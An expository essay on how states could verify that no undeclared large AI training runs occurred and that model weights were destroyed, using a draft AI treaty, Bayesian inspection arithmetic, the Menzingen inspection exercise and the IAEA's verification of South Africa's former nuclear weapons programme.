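# Proving That No Undeclared AI Training Took Place and That Model Weights Were Destroyed

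## What it means to prove that something did not happen

Arms control agreements usually provide for verification, the procedures each party uses to check that the others keep to the terms. Most of these procedures deal with things that exist. Inspectors count missiles, weigh nuclear material and compare serial numbers with a list. Some proposals for limiting advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would also ask states to support two claims about absence: that nobody in the state trained a large AI model outside its declared projects, and that no copy of a particular model remains anywhere.

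A present-day AI model consists mainly of its weights, a set of numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone who has the files and suitable hardware can run the model. A training run produces the weights through a long computation that repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's output. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters. This definition includes post-training, the further training of a model after its initial run, but excludes inference, the use of a finished model, which does not change the weights.

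The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art of August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Computing power is the rate at which hardware can perform these operations, and it can be measured in H100-equivalents, whatever the make of the hardware. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that can perform 990 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit format.

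Verification involves a prover, whose compliance is in question, and a verifier, who must judge it. In a treaty between rivals, each state plays both roles. A state can also set out on its own initiative to prove its compliance to an international audience, which Patton and Podvig (2025) describe as "demonstrative verification" in *Verification Without a Treaty*. They want such a state to follow a detailed protocol and rely on open data, possibly with independent observers present.

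The process normally starts with a declaration, in which the prover states what chips, facilities, training runs or weights it has. The declaration is correct if everything in it is as stated, and complete if it leaves out nothing that belongs there. Correctness is easier to test because inspectors can go to the places the declaration lists. Completeness depends on whether there are places it doesn't list, which inspectors had to assess in South Africa after that country declared its nuclear material. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the AI problem the same way. A verifier has to check that the declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, either inside a known data centre or on chips the verifier doesn't know about.

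### Which agreements would need such proofs

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It aims to postpone AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades, through a coalition led by the United States and China. Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a party must notify the coalition's technical body in advance, give its staff access to code and data, and accept monitoring. The article also requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, but the accompanying commentary describes reporting without approval, an inconsistency that would have to be resolved before signing. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP are unrestricted.

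Nobody can observe FLOP from outside a building, so the draft regulates the chips instead. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be housed in a declared facility that is open to monitoring. Each party has 120 days to find and consolidate its clusters and submit a register of their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It must then update the register at least every 90 days.

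The figure of 16 follows from the FLOP limits. Scher and colleagues assume H100s running in a faster 8-bit format at half their peak rate, which makes about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second for 16 chips. Such a cluster needs 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore do the kind of training that the draft permits without oversight, but would need a good deal of patience to do what it prohibits. The same arithmetic is less comforting for larger clusters. At that rate 1,000 hidden H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, and Scher and colleagues think it unclear whether states could find a site of that size. (They expect sites with 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find.)

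The draft therefore depends on a proof of completeness, which it openly acknowledges is hard. A government could undermine its own search for domestic chips. To address this, the draft adds intelligence gathering, protection for whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits at short notice to suspected sites. However, a challenge inspection requires consensus in an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other country would still have its own intelligence services and could learn something from the refusal.

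The draft's rules on training do not require anyone to destroy weights. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have weights that anyone can download. Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people from using them and aim only to prevent large modifications. If a party discovers a run above the limit, Article IV requires it to report and halt the run, but sets no rule for the weights already produced. States that wanted to undo a violation rather than just interrupt it would have to demand that those weights be destroyed, and would then need some reason to believe that this had happened.

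Rules milder than a ban also depend on completeness. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test new frontier models for their usefulness in building weapons of mass destruction before deploying them widely. Such a rule achieves little if a state can train a second model in secret without testing it.

The arrangements that the United States and China announced in late 2026 are much more modest. In September, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two governments would create a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. At a later meeting in Shenzhen, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained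 how that will work. As described, none of these steps limits training or obliges anyone to destroy weights. Researchers have gone further. In November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examined in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* how the two countries could turn governance goals into concrete claims that a verifier can check. They caution that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more research and testing.

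### Bounded and unbounded negatives

Whether a claim of absence can be proved depends on its domain, the set of places and times in which the thing would have to be if the claim were false. For the claim "there is no warhead in this building", the domain is small and clearly bounded. Inspectors can enter each room and open or measure each container large enough to hold a warhead. They may still make mistakes, but they can tell when they have searched the whole domain.

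The claim that no copy of a file exists anywhere covers every storage device on Earth, including those in drawers and those without a network connection, so an inspector could never finish searching for one. A file has no characteristic weight or radiation that a detector could pick up. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so an inspector who finds the original in place, or watches its owner erase it, learns nothing about whether copies exist.

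The same contrast appears in nuclear disarmament. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) considers an agreement under which Russia and the United States would withdraw their shorter-range nuclear weapons from the storage sites near their bases. Inspectors would have to confirm absence at a limited number of known sites. Complete disarmament would require confirming absence throughout a state's territory, and Podvig expects that virtually any facility would then have to be open to a challenge inspection. The first task is smaller partly because it assumes that states keep their nuclear weapons in dedicated bunkers with guards and fences, which other states have watched by satellite for years. That assumption would fail if a government were willing to keep a warhead in an ordinary building, such as a barn.

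Undeclared training is harder to rule out than an object in a building, but easier than a hidden file. A run above 10^24 FLOP needs a large number of specialised chips or a very long time, and the chips need electricity and cooling. If inspectors could count and locate all the world's chips, the search would be bounded. But a claim that no training took place covers a whole period, while a warhead treaty may require only that a bunker be empty on the day of inspection. Chips that finished a forbidden run last month look like any others. By then the only product of the violation may be the weights, which fit on a storage device small enough to carry in a bag.

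### An experiment in confirming absence

Even a well-bounded negative can be hard to prove in practice. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) tested one on 8 March 2023 at a former air defence site near Menzingen in Switzerland. The site measures about 600 by 400 metres and has 32 hardened bunkers, each roughly four metres by seven. Six participants played inspectors, six played hosts, and six observed. The exercise used a fictional treaty that required the removal of all nuclear weapons from such sites, and a written protocol specified what the inspectors could do.

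The hosts first gave the inspectors a site diagram, which served as the declaration and divided the buildings into those that could hold nuclear weapons and auxiliary ones that could not. The inspectors walked the grounds to check it and found several structures it did not show, including an underground bunker. The hosts said the bunker belonged to the launch control system and refused to open it, so the inspectors measured and photographed the door and concluded that the bunker looked identical from outside to the declared storage bunkers. They also found garages, marked as auxiliary, that could in principle have held a weapon. The declaration was thus incomplete even for a single fenced site, in a scripted exercise among cooperative people. Podvig concluded that inspectors should have the right to enter every building inside the perimeter, however the host has labelled it.

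The protocol allowed the inspectors to look inside two storage bunkers, where simple methods worked well. The inspectors compared the rooms with floor plans. At their request, the hosts opened boxes, pushed in a tarpaulin to show that the space beneath it was empty, and tapped on a container so that the inspectors could hear whether it was hollow. Closed containers were checked with radiation measurements, which a separate article, *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe* (Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, 2023), also describes. For these measurements, the organisers had set up four more bunkers, two with radioactive sources in the containers and two with empty containers, and the inspectors did not know which were which.

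Finding the sources was easy. A neutron detector first measures the background, and under the protocol, a count near the container more than four standard deviations above the background would trigger an alarm. With a background of 13 counts in 150 seconds, the limit was 13 + 4√13, or 28 after rounding up. The container with the neutron source gave 4,485 counts.

The empty container in the next bunker gave 45 counts, also above the limit, so the inspectors recorded an anomaly, and their report left open whether the site was free of nuclear weapons. The cause, which emerged only after the experiment, was neutrons leaking in from the source in the neighbouring bunker. After the organisers removed the sources, the same spot gave 1.5 counts. The inspectors had measured the background outdoors because they could not move the container. A background measurement inside the bunker would have included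 the leak. The gamma-ray test of the other empty container also came close to a false alarm, with 130 counts above background in the plutonium range against a limit of 146.

Nobody at Menzingen was cheating, but the inspectors still left without clearing the host. Under a real treaty, the anomaly would not have led automatically to an accusation, because a commission would have considered it alongside other information. Podvig's main conclusion is that inspectors need a baseline for everything they measure: the buildings, the satellite pictures and the local radiation. Podvig also thinks that inspections rarely, if ever, catch a violation directly. In past cases, the most reliable sign of trouble was a state's unwillingness to cooperate or explain. Inspections are therefore also useful for testing how a government responds to difficult questions.

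### What a search that finds nothing is worth

A search that finds nothing is evidence that nothing is hidden. The strength of that evidence can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, from two numbers. The prior, p, is the probability before the search that the prover is hiding something. The detection probability, d, is the probability that the search finds the hidden thing if there is one.

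Take 1,000 imaginary cases with a prior of 10%. In 100 of them there is something to find. A search with a detection probability of 95% finds it in 95 cases and misses it in 5. In the other 900 cases there is nothing, and the search rightly finds nothing. That makes 905 searches without a find, of which 5 missed a violation, so the remaining probability is 5/905, or about 0.6%. A search with a detection probability of 30% misses 70 violations and leaves 70/970, or about 7%. In general:

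P(hidden | no find) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p))

The weak search lowers the verifier's estimate of the chance of a violation only from 10% to 7%, even if it was long, expensive and conscientious. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a violation if there was one, and effort is a poor guide to that.

The prior matters as well, as the following values show.

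| Suspicion before the search | After a 30% search | After a 60% search | After a 95% search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 5% |

Two governments can accept the same inspection report and agree on how good the search was, yet still disagree by a factor of a hundred about the probability of a violation, because one of them began with far more distrust. This is a problem for an agreement between rivals, who tend to start with the level of distrust in the bottom row. How low the probability must be is a political decision that depends on the stakes.

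Both inputs are hard to estimate. The prior is a judgement about another government's intentions. The detection probability, d, can in principle be estimated from trials in which one team hides something and another looks for it, but a trial only tests the hiding places the first team thought of. If d is uncertain, the verifier should average over its possible values. Suppose a search is equally likely to have a 95% or a 30% chance of detecting a violation. Its effective detection probability is then 62.5%, and finding nothing lowers a prior of 10% to about 4%. This is roughly seven times the probability that would remain if the search were known to have a 95% chance of detection.

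The formula above also assumes that searches never raise false alarms, which Menzingen shows is optimistic. With a false alarm rate f, the probability that an alarm is genuine is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). If the prior p is 10%, the detection probability d is 95% and f is 5%, that probability is about 68%, so about one alarm in three would be raised against an innocent state. Verifiers can lower that share by requiring a stronger signal before they raise an alarm, but they will then miss more real violations. They can also follow up each alarm with a second, different check, which is how the Menzingen anomaly was explained.

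### How many sites to inspect

Inspectors seldom have the staff to visit every site, and so they draw a random sample. Suppose there are N candidate sites, D of them conceal a violation, and the inspectors visit n. A given hidden site escapes if it is among the N − n that they skip, which has the probability 1 − n/N. All D of them escape with a probability of roughly

P(no find) ≈ (1 − n/N)^D

For a 95% chance of at least one find, this must not exceed 5%. Solving for n gives

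n ≈ N(1 − 0.05^(1/D))

With 1,000 sites and 10 hidden violations, the tenth root of 0.05 is 0.741, and n is 259. This approximation treats the violations as independent. An exact calculation, which accounts for each violation at an unvisited site leaving fewer unvisited sites for the others, gives 258. Visiting about a quarter of the sites is enough because the violator escapes detection only if inspectors miss all ten violations.

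If the violator puts everything in one place (D = 1), inspectors need 950 visits by the same formula. The 259 inspections that worked well against ten hidden sites would have only a 26% chance of finding a single one. If they found nothing, a 10% prior probability of a violation would fall to no less than 7.6%. Random inspection therefore works much better against violations that a state must spread out or repeat than against a single secret data centre.

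Actual proposals allow only a small number of inspections. At Menzingen the inspectors could enter two storage bunkers. On a site with 32 bunkers, a random choice of two has a 76% chance of hitting at least one weapon if half the bunkers are in use, and a 6% chance if only one is. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory. Spread at random over 1,000 sites with 10 hidden violations, they would have about an 18% chance of finding at least one. The draft reserves challenge inspections for sites about which there is credible information, so the real chance could be higher, but that would depend heavily on the information.

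Imperfect inspections raise the figures further. If inspectors recognise a hidden facility only half the time when they visit one, the 259 visits become 518. The calculation also assumes that the hidden facilities are on the list of candidate sites, because inspecting more of the listed sites cannot find a facility that is not listed.

The formula leaves out one advantage of sampling. The prover does not know which sites the inspectors will choose and cannot move everything in time. Podvig makes the same point about satellites. An inspected state knows roughly when military reconnaissance satellites pass over, but not which commercial satellites the other side has hired, so it can never be sure that a removal will go unseen. A moderate chance of detection may therefore deter a government that has much to lose from exposure, but it will do less to deter one that expects a decisive gain from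 a single successful violation.

### Methods that share a blind spot

A verifier can combine several mediocre methods into a good one if the methods fail independently. Two searches that each detect a violation 70% of the time will both miss it in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases, so together they detect it 91% of the time. Six such searches detect it 99.9% of the time, and if all six find nothing, a 10% prior probability of a violation falls to less than one in 12,000.

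Suppose instead that a fifth of the possible hiding places are invisible to every method. Each method still detects 70% of violations overall, so it must find 87.5% of those in the visible places. Two methods together detect 79% of violations, and six detect 80%. Further methods add almost nothing because nearly all the violations still undetected are in the shared blind spot. Six unsuccessful searches lower the probability of a violation from 10% to only about 2%, which is more than 250 times the figure for independent methods. Even this result is optimistic for the verifier, because it assumes that violators choose their hiding places at random. A violator who knows where the blind spot is will hide there, and the detection probability will then be close to zero however many methods are used.

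Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for AI, which they describe as largely independent. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, taps attached to the network between chips, and external sensors for quantities such as power use. The other three, which depend on people, are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Because the technical layers work by different physical means, a flaw in one need not affect another. But a tap or power meter measures only the chips it is attached to, so neither can monitor a data centre that the verifier does not know about. Baker and colleagues therefore assign each layer separate mechanisms for known and hidden facilities.

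The weaknesses of whistleblowing and interviews overlap more directly. Baker and colleagues judge that whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and interviews on how well the accomplices lie. A small, devoted staff would weaken both. Yet these are the layers that states could set up soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could probably circumvent the on-chip and off-chip layers until there is substantial progress in research and infrastructure, so an agreement signed before then would depend mainly on what people are willing to reveal.

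## How inspectors tested South Africa's nuclear declaration

South Africa is the only country known to have built nuclear weapons itself and then given them up voluntarily. It built and dismantled them in secret and told the world afterwards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, had to use old records, leftover parts and measurements to work out whether the country had declared everything.

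The inspectors were mainly concerned with uranium. Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs, and enrichment raises that share. The state-owned Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) had two enrichment plants near Pretoria. Its pilot plant, the Y-Plant, made all the country's highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is at least 20% uranium-235. The larger Z-Plant made only low-enriched uranium for a power station. Armscor, the state arms manufacturer, built most of the weapons from the AEC's HEU.

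In November 1989 the government decided to end the programme, which had produced six finished devices and parts of a seventh. According to the chronology in the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction on 26 February 1990. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a state without nuclear weapons on 10 July 1991. The weapons no longer existed by then, but Armscor did not return the last of the melted-down HEU to the AEC until 6 September. On 16 September the government signed a safeguards agreement that opened all its nuclear material to inspection, and on 30 October it submitted an initial inventory.

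The inventory included hundreds of kilograms of HEU but did not mention weapons. The agreement did not require it to, because a new member of the NPT has to declare its current material and facilities, not how it used them in the past.

### Correctness and completeness in practice

The IAEA had long experience of checking correctness. Inspectors compared each facility's itemised list with the material there and measured samples. In 1992 they checked the stock at all the facilities almost simultaneously, which made it hard to show the same material twice. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) describes the work from the inspectors' side. The initial inventory needed a number of corrections, as the inspectors had expected. Some fixed errors, and others replaced estimates with measurements, for instance of uranium that operators recovered while cleaning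 old equipment.

Checking that the inventory left nothing out was a newer task than checking that its entries were correct. In September 1991 the IAEA's member states asked its Director General, Hans Blix, to take it on, and he appointed a separate team of senior staff. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the American national laboratory PNNL, former inspectors recall a long discussion in Blix's office, which concluded that a correct inventory could still be incomplete.

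The team estimated how much highly enriched uranium (HEU) South Africa could have made and compared that with the amount it had declared, because they could not search a whole country for a few hundred kilograms of metal.

### The uranium balance

A material balance compares what went into a process with what came out, what remains, and what the operator knows was lost. For example, *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) estimates that Armscor received 478 kg of HEU for the weapons programme. Of this, 385 kg ended up in the seven weapon cores, 88 kg became scrap that the AEC recycled, and about 6 kg was lost, which accounts for the full amount apart from rounding.

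For the enrichment plant, the inspectors could use the fact that enrichment does not create uranium-235. It only moves it from one stream of uranium to another. The Y-Plant took in natural uranium as feed and produced HEU, some low-enriched uranium, and a large quantity of depleted uranium, known as tails. Let F, H, L and T be the kilograms of uranium in these four streams, and f, h, l and t the share of uranium-235 in each. Total uranium and uranium-235 must both balance:

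F = H + L + T

fF = hH + lL + tT

Multiplying the first equation by f and subtracting it from the second gives

(h − f)H + (l − f)L = (f − t)T

The left side is the extra uranium-235 in the products, compared with the same weight of natural uranium. The right side is the uranium-235 missing from the waste. Inspectors can therefore estimate how much HEU a plant made without seeing any of it, if they know how much waste there is and what it contains.

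The IAEA did not publish South Africa's figures, but *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) calculated the balance from numbers that South African officials had disclosed and others that Cochran had obtained elsewhere. The Y-Plant left 370,643 kg of tails with an average of 0.456% uranium-235. Natural uranium contains 0.711%, so each kilogram of tails had lost 0.00255 kg of uranium-235, for a total of 945 kg. Cochran then divided the tails among the plant's tasks, partly by assumption.

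| What the plant was doing | Tails (kg) | Uranium-235 missing from them (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Filling up at start, before any product | 37,000 | 94 |
| Making research reactor fuel | 13,895 | 35 |
| Making power reactor fuel | 24,711 | 63 |
| Making HEU for weapons | 295,038 | 752 |

The 752 kg in the last row is only the uranium-235 in excess of what the same weight of natural uranium would contain. With that natural amount included, the total is 758 kg of uranium-235, in about 843 kg of HEU enriched to 90%.

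This estimate was very uncertain because the AEC had measured its HEU carefully but not its tails, which plant managers regarded as having little financial value. The uranium-235 content of the tails had varied between 0.2% and 0.6% over the plant's life. The tails were also layered inside some 600 cylinders, so a single sample might represent only one of a cylinder's five or six layers. The AEC put the standard deviation of the average content at 0.071 percentage points. Over 370,643 kg, that comes to 263 kg of uranium-235, and the usual margin of two standard deviations is 526 kg.

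Officials did not disclose how much uranium-235 was missing from the declared stock, only that the margin was more than five times the actual discrepancy. Cochran inferred a gap of 88 to 105 kg, enough for about two more weapons. A small error could innocently explain this gap. It would vanish if the tails contained 0.482% uranium-235 on average instead of 0.456%, a difference of little more than a third of a standard deviation.

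However, the same uncertainty would also have hidden a real violation. Each South African weapon contained just under 50 kg of uranium-235, by Albright's figures for the cores. If a verifier raised an alarm whenever the gap exceeded 526 kg, and measurement errors followed a bell curve, an honest state would set off the alarm 2.3% of the time and a state that had removed 50 kg would set it off 3.5% of the time. Even a state that had removed 300 kg, enough for six weapons, would be detected only about one time in five. A verifier who initially saw a 10% chance that one weapon's worth was missing would still see a 9.9% chance if no alarm sounded. With the tails measured this badly, the uranium balance alone could not have shown whether a weapon's worth of uranium was missing.

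### Rebuilding fifteen years of production

The inspectors needed an estimate that did not depend on the tails, and they found one in the plant's records. At first the AEC offered only the operating records of the Y-Plant. The team considered this insufficient, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), and the AEC then agreed to provide the accounts of both plants, electricity consumption since 1980, and the history of all imports and transfers. Safeguards agreements require states to keep such records for only five years, but South Africa still had many from as far back as the mid-1970s.

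The team used these papers to reconstruct the Y-Plant's operations day by day. The records gave the number of separation units in service, the rate and composition of the feed, and the flows of product and tails. Technical reports described chemical losses specific to the plant's mixture of gases. The plant had also had long interruptions, including one that began with an accident in August 1979 and stopped HEU production until July 1981. The inspectors checked the records at random and closely examined the periods when output had fluctuated. One of them told PNNL that they had recreated 15 years of operations with hand calculators.

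This gave an estimate of how much HEU the plant could have made, regardless of what the tails contained. It was probably a much more sensitive test than the uranium balance. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated in 1994 that the plant could have made about 60 kg of 90% enriched uranium, roughly enough for one weapon, if it had spent a year making nothing else. To hide the material for one extra weapon, the operators would have had to keep about a year's production out of the daily logs. In September 1993 the IAEA concluded that the plant's capacity was consistent with the declared HEU, but it gave no margin of error for the estimate.

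South Africa had supplied all of these records itself, and it might have written a second, false set. The inspectors therefore took small samples of the paper to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, which dated the paper and ink and all confirmed the dates on the records. The inspector who led the enrichment review had never doubted the records, because after a while he could recognise the individual operators' habits, which he did not think anyone could fake.

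The team also checked the steps where uranium was converted from one chemical form to another. Enrichment plants need uranium hexafluoride gas, while bombs and some reactor fuels need uranium metal. Operators make the metal by reacting uranium tetrafluoride with calcium or magnesium, which leaves slag in proportion to the metal produced. Each conversion has its own accounts and residue, so anyone who diverted uranium at one step would also have to falsify the evidence at the next. The IAEA drew up balances for the plants that converted HEU and made it into fuel, and found that the declared stock matched what the Y-Plant had sent them.

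The inspectors also had to rule out the use of slightly enriched uranium as feed, which can let a plant make more HEU than a balance based on natural uranium would suggest. South Africa had imported low-enriched uranium in 1981. Samples gave no sign that the AEC had used it as feed, but the AEC withheld the shipping documents to protect its suppliers, so the inspectors could not check its import figures against the sellers' papers.

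### How the discrepancies shrank

The first report, in September 1992, acknowledged "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium-235 balances of both plants but stated that the team had "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete. These statements are compatible because measurements this poor could be expected to show a gap even if the operator was honest.

The team examined the Y-Plant first because only that plant had made material for weapons. The team re-examined particular periods of operation and shutdown, and the records of HEU that workers had recovered from the equipment after the plant closed. This explained much of the gap. By September 1993 the IAEA considered it "reasonable to conclude" that the amounts of product and tails were consistent with the amount of feed, given the normal uncertainty of such records. It did not disclose the size of the remaining gap.

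The inspectors took longer to check the Z-Plant but reached a clearer answer. Von Baeckmann and colleagues describe how the team modelled the plant's operation day by day and compared its operating records with its accounts. For one period, the operating records showed far more uranium-235 going into the tails store than the accounts did. The accountants had entered the values the tails were supposed to have instead of the measured ones. Samples from the stored cylinders confirmed the operators' figures, and correcting the accounts removed most of the gap.

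This is the best evidence in the case, because the inspectors used a physical measurement to decide between two documents. They could do this because the tails were still there to sample.

### Two sites the inspectors had already visited

The completeness team also looked for undeclared facilities. In 1992 it visited every place it asked to see, including two that South Africa had not listed. One was Building 5000, an empty building on the edge of the Pelindaba nuclear centre, which the IAEA knew about from Western intelligence. The AEC described it as an abandoned laboratory for reactor research. The other was Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari desert, where the inspectors found a corrugated metal building with a large concrete ramp on its floor. They took environmental samples at both sites. The IAEA reported no evidence of past or present testing of nuclear explosive devices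 at Vastrap.

On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told Parliament that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and destroyed them. It then emerged that workers had dug two shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s for underground nuclear tests, and that one shaft was under a building, apparently the one the inspectors had visited. In Building 5000, scientists had briefly started a chain reaction in the HEU for the first device to check their calculations. Von Baeckmann and colleagues note that South African officials had readily let the inspectors into both places but had claimed not to know exactly what had happened there.

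The 1992 statement about Vastrap was true, because no nuclear explosion had taken place there. Environmental sampling was good at detecting the traces of an explosion, but it was almost useless for detecting that a shaft had been dug at the site, because an unused shaft leaves no such traces.

The uranium itself was more revealing. Demetrius Perricos, who headed the team, told PNNL that if de Klerk had not spoken, the IAEA would have had to, because nobody makes that much HEU just to fuel a small research reactor. Cochran estimated that the reactor, Safari-1, needed about 3.6 kg of uranium-235 a year at the reduced power it was then running at. The HEU that had been in the weapons programme would have fuelled it for more than a century. A correct and complete inventory of material therefore exposed a programme that the state did not have to declare and was trying to hide.

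### Checking weapons that no longer existed

After de Klerk's disclosure, the inspectors now had to establish that South Africa had built only six devices and part of a seventh, and that nothing usable remained. Much of the evidence was gone. The government had ordered the destruction of the programme's documents on 17 March 1993 and finished destroying them on 23 March, the day before de Klerk's speech.

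Armscor had kept no record of how it took apart the experimental models or the first device, which it had intended only for a demonstration. Neither Armscor nor the AEC had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices, because they regarded it as ordinary metal. The IAEA could say only that it saw no sign that substantial amounts were missing.

The loss mattered less for the HEU, because Armscor's dismantling records for the cores had survived and the inspectors could match them with the AEC's separate accounts of what it had sent out and received back. They concluded that the weapons programme had returned all the HEU supplied to it. For the other parts, they had logbooks describing how Armscor had built each weapon, short handwritten lists of what it had dismantled, and some damaged components. The serial numbers on the components matched those in the logbooks.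 Interviews with the people who had run the programme filled in its dates and aims.

Secrecy complicated the inspection because South Africa did not want foreign specialists to study its weapon designs, and the IAEA may not spread such knowledge among its own staff. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, recalls that he was the only IAEA employee cleared to examine the designs, although a Russian contractor helped on one visit. Many of the documents were in Afrikaans. Perricos found a Norwegian colleague who could read Afrikaans after years in a Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, and they spent about four days in a vault cross-checking papers.

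The team considered a component destroyed if nobody could measure its critical dimensions or recognise its function, or if restoring it would take longer or cost more than designing or building it again. The IAEA applied a similar test to the Vastrap shafts, which workers filled with sand and reinforced concrete in July 1993 while inspectors watched.

The inspectors then wanted the remaining weapon records destroyed too, since anyone who had them could start again. Trucks took the papers into the desert for burning. South Africa said there were no copies, and it had forbidden copying for its own security, but Perricos acknowledged that the inspectors could not know whether any existed.

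The first lesson Kelley draws in his later study in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley 2023) is that states should not destroy evidence before others have had time to analyse it properly. In the late 1990s, the IAEA also lost most of its own detailed files on the South African visits. Some turned up in 2008, but a clerk destroyed them.

### The last waste drums

Some of the uranium was hard to account for because it was in thousands of drums of contaminated filters, scrap and residues on a hill at Pelindaba. To complete the material balance, the inspectors needed at least a rough estimate of how much uranium the drums contained. A random sample might include the last drum in the last row, which was hard to reach, and there were cobras and pythons among the drums. Measuring the contents took years. According to Albright, the work slightly raised the declared stock of HEU. Kelley writes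 that work on some of the waste ended in 2012, and treats the waste as an accounting problem that gave no reason to fear a new weapons programme.

By then the IAEA had reached its conclusion about the country as a whole. South Africa had accepted an additional protocol in 2002, which gave inspectors wider rights to information and access. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* records that the IAEA's statement for 2010 included South Africa for the first time among the states where it had found "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities". On that basis, the IAEA concluded that in these states "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". In *Statement by Ambassador Abdul Samad Minty*, from November 2011, South Africa's governor at the IAEA pointed out that this had taken nearly 18 years from the end of the weapons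 programme. The IAEA drew its conclusion while some of the waste was still unmeasured, presumably because no plausible amount in the drums could have changed it.

### Why most people believed it, and who did not

The inspectors credited much of their success to access. South Africa promised in writing that they could go anywhere at any time, and it kept the promise. The team used intelligence from other governments to decide where to look and, later, to help confirm that it had seen all the relevant sites. It could also question the engineers who had run the plants and built the weapons.

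The government wanted to be believed because it expected white minority rule to end and wanted to leave a clear record. But the AEC's chief executive said that it had delayed the disclosure, partly for fear of confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. The African National Congress, then the main opposition movement, had accused the government of hiding weapon-grade uranium, and pressure from these accusations contributed to the announcement.

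By agreement, inspectors still could not investigate foreign suppliers, who might have faced prosecution for breaking sanctions, or the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the weapons. Kelley judges that these restrictions did not harm the main findings. But he also reports that in 1993 one of the former weapon facilities was making magnets of a type used in enrichment centrifuges. He suspects that the magnets may have helped the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, which sold enrichment technology to Libya and other countries. Checking South Africa's uranium stock could not have revealed such trade.

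Cochran's doubts were statistical. The government expected a better measurement of the tails to close the gap, but Cochran thought it could just as well widen it. He wrote in 1994 that only South Africa knew whether the missing uranium-235 was in the tails or hidden, and called for new measurements. His argument about the balance is sound, but he did not address the independent estimate of the plant's capacity, which the IAEA had announced the year before. Outsiders could not check that estimate either, because the IAEA kept the figures confidential.

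American intelligence analysts had a different worry: that some of the material might have gone to another country. According to the History News Network, no evidence that the declaration was deceptive has emerged since majority rule began. This gives the declaration some support, because the new government had no reason to protect the old one's secrets, and anyone who knew of hidden uranium had less to fear from speaking.

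### What carries over to AI

The capacity test has a fairly close counterpart in AI, because a chip can perform only so many operations in a second, just as an enrichment plant can separate only so much uranium in a day. If a verifier knows which chips a state has and when they were running, it can calculate the largest training run they could have completed and compare that with the declared work. The verifier can also treat the production and sale of chips as a material balance. South Africa's case depended on records that its operators happened to keep, so an AI agreement could require every data centre to keep detailed logs from the first day.

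Enriching uranium leaves behind a large mass of depleted uranium, which inspectors can sample decades later to decide between two conflicting accounts. A training run leaves no such material because it turns electricity into heat, which disperses, so a verifier has to collect physical evidence while the chips are working. Inspectors also can't date digital logs the way they can date ink, and a state can write false logs in an afternoon unless someone locked the contents of the real ones when they were created.

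The time scales also differ. The Y-Plant needed about a year to make enough HEU for one weapon, so its daily logs contained a long record of the work, whereas 1,000 hidden H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in under two weeks.

The greatest difference between South Africa's case and AI is that a developer who hands over a model's weights may still have a copy. HEU in the AEC's store could not also be in a bomb, so once the records showed that all of it had been returned, the inspectors could conclude that the weapons had no cores. They faced the problem of copies only with the design papers, and they burned the ones they had without knowing whether others existed. They could accept this uncertainty because a bomb design is of little use without HEU, which was under safeguards. Someone with a copy of a model's weights needs only ordinary access to suitable chips to use them.

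## Iraq, Syria and Iran: absence claims without enough evidence

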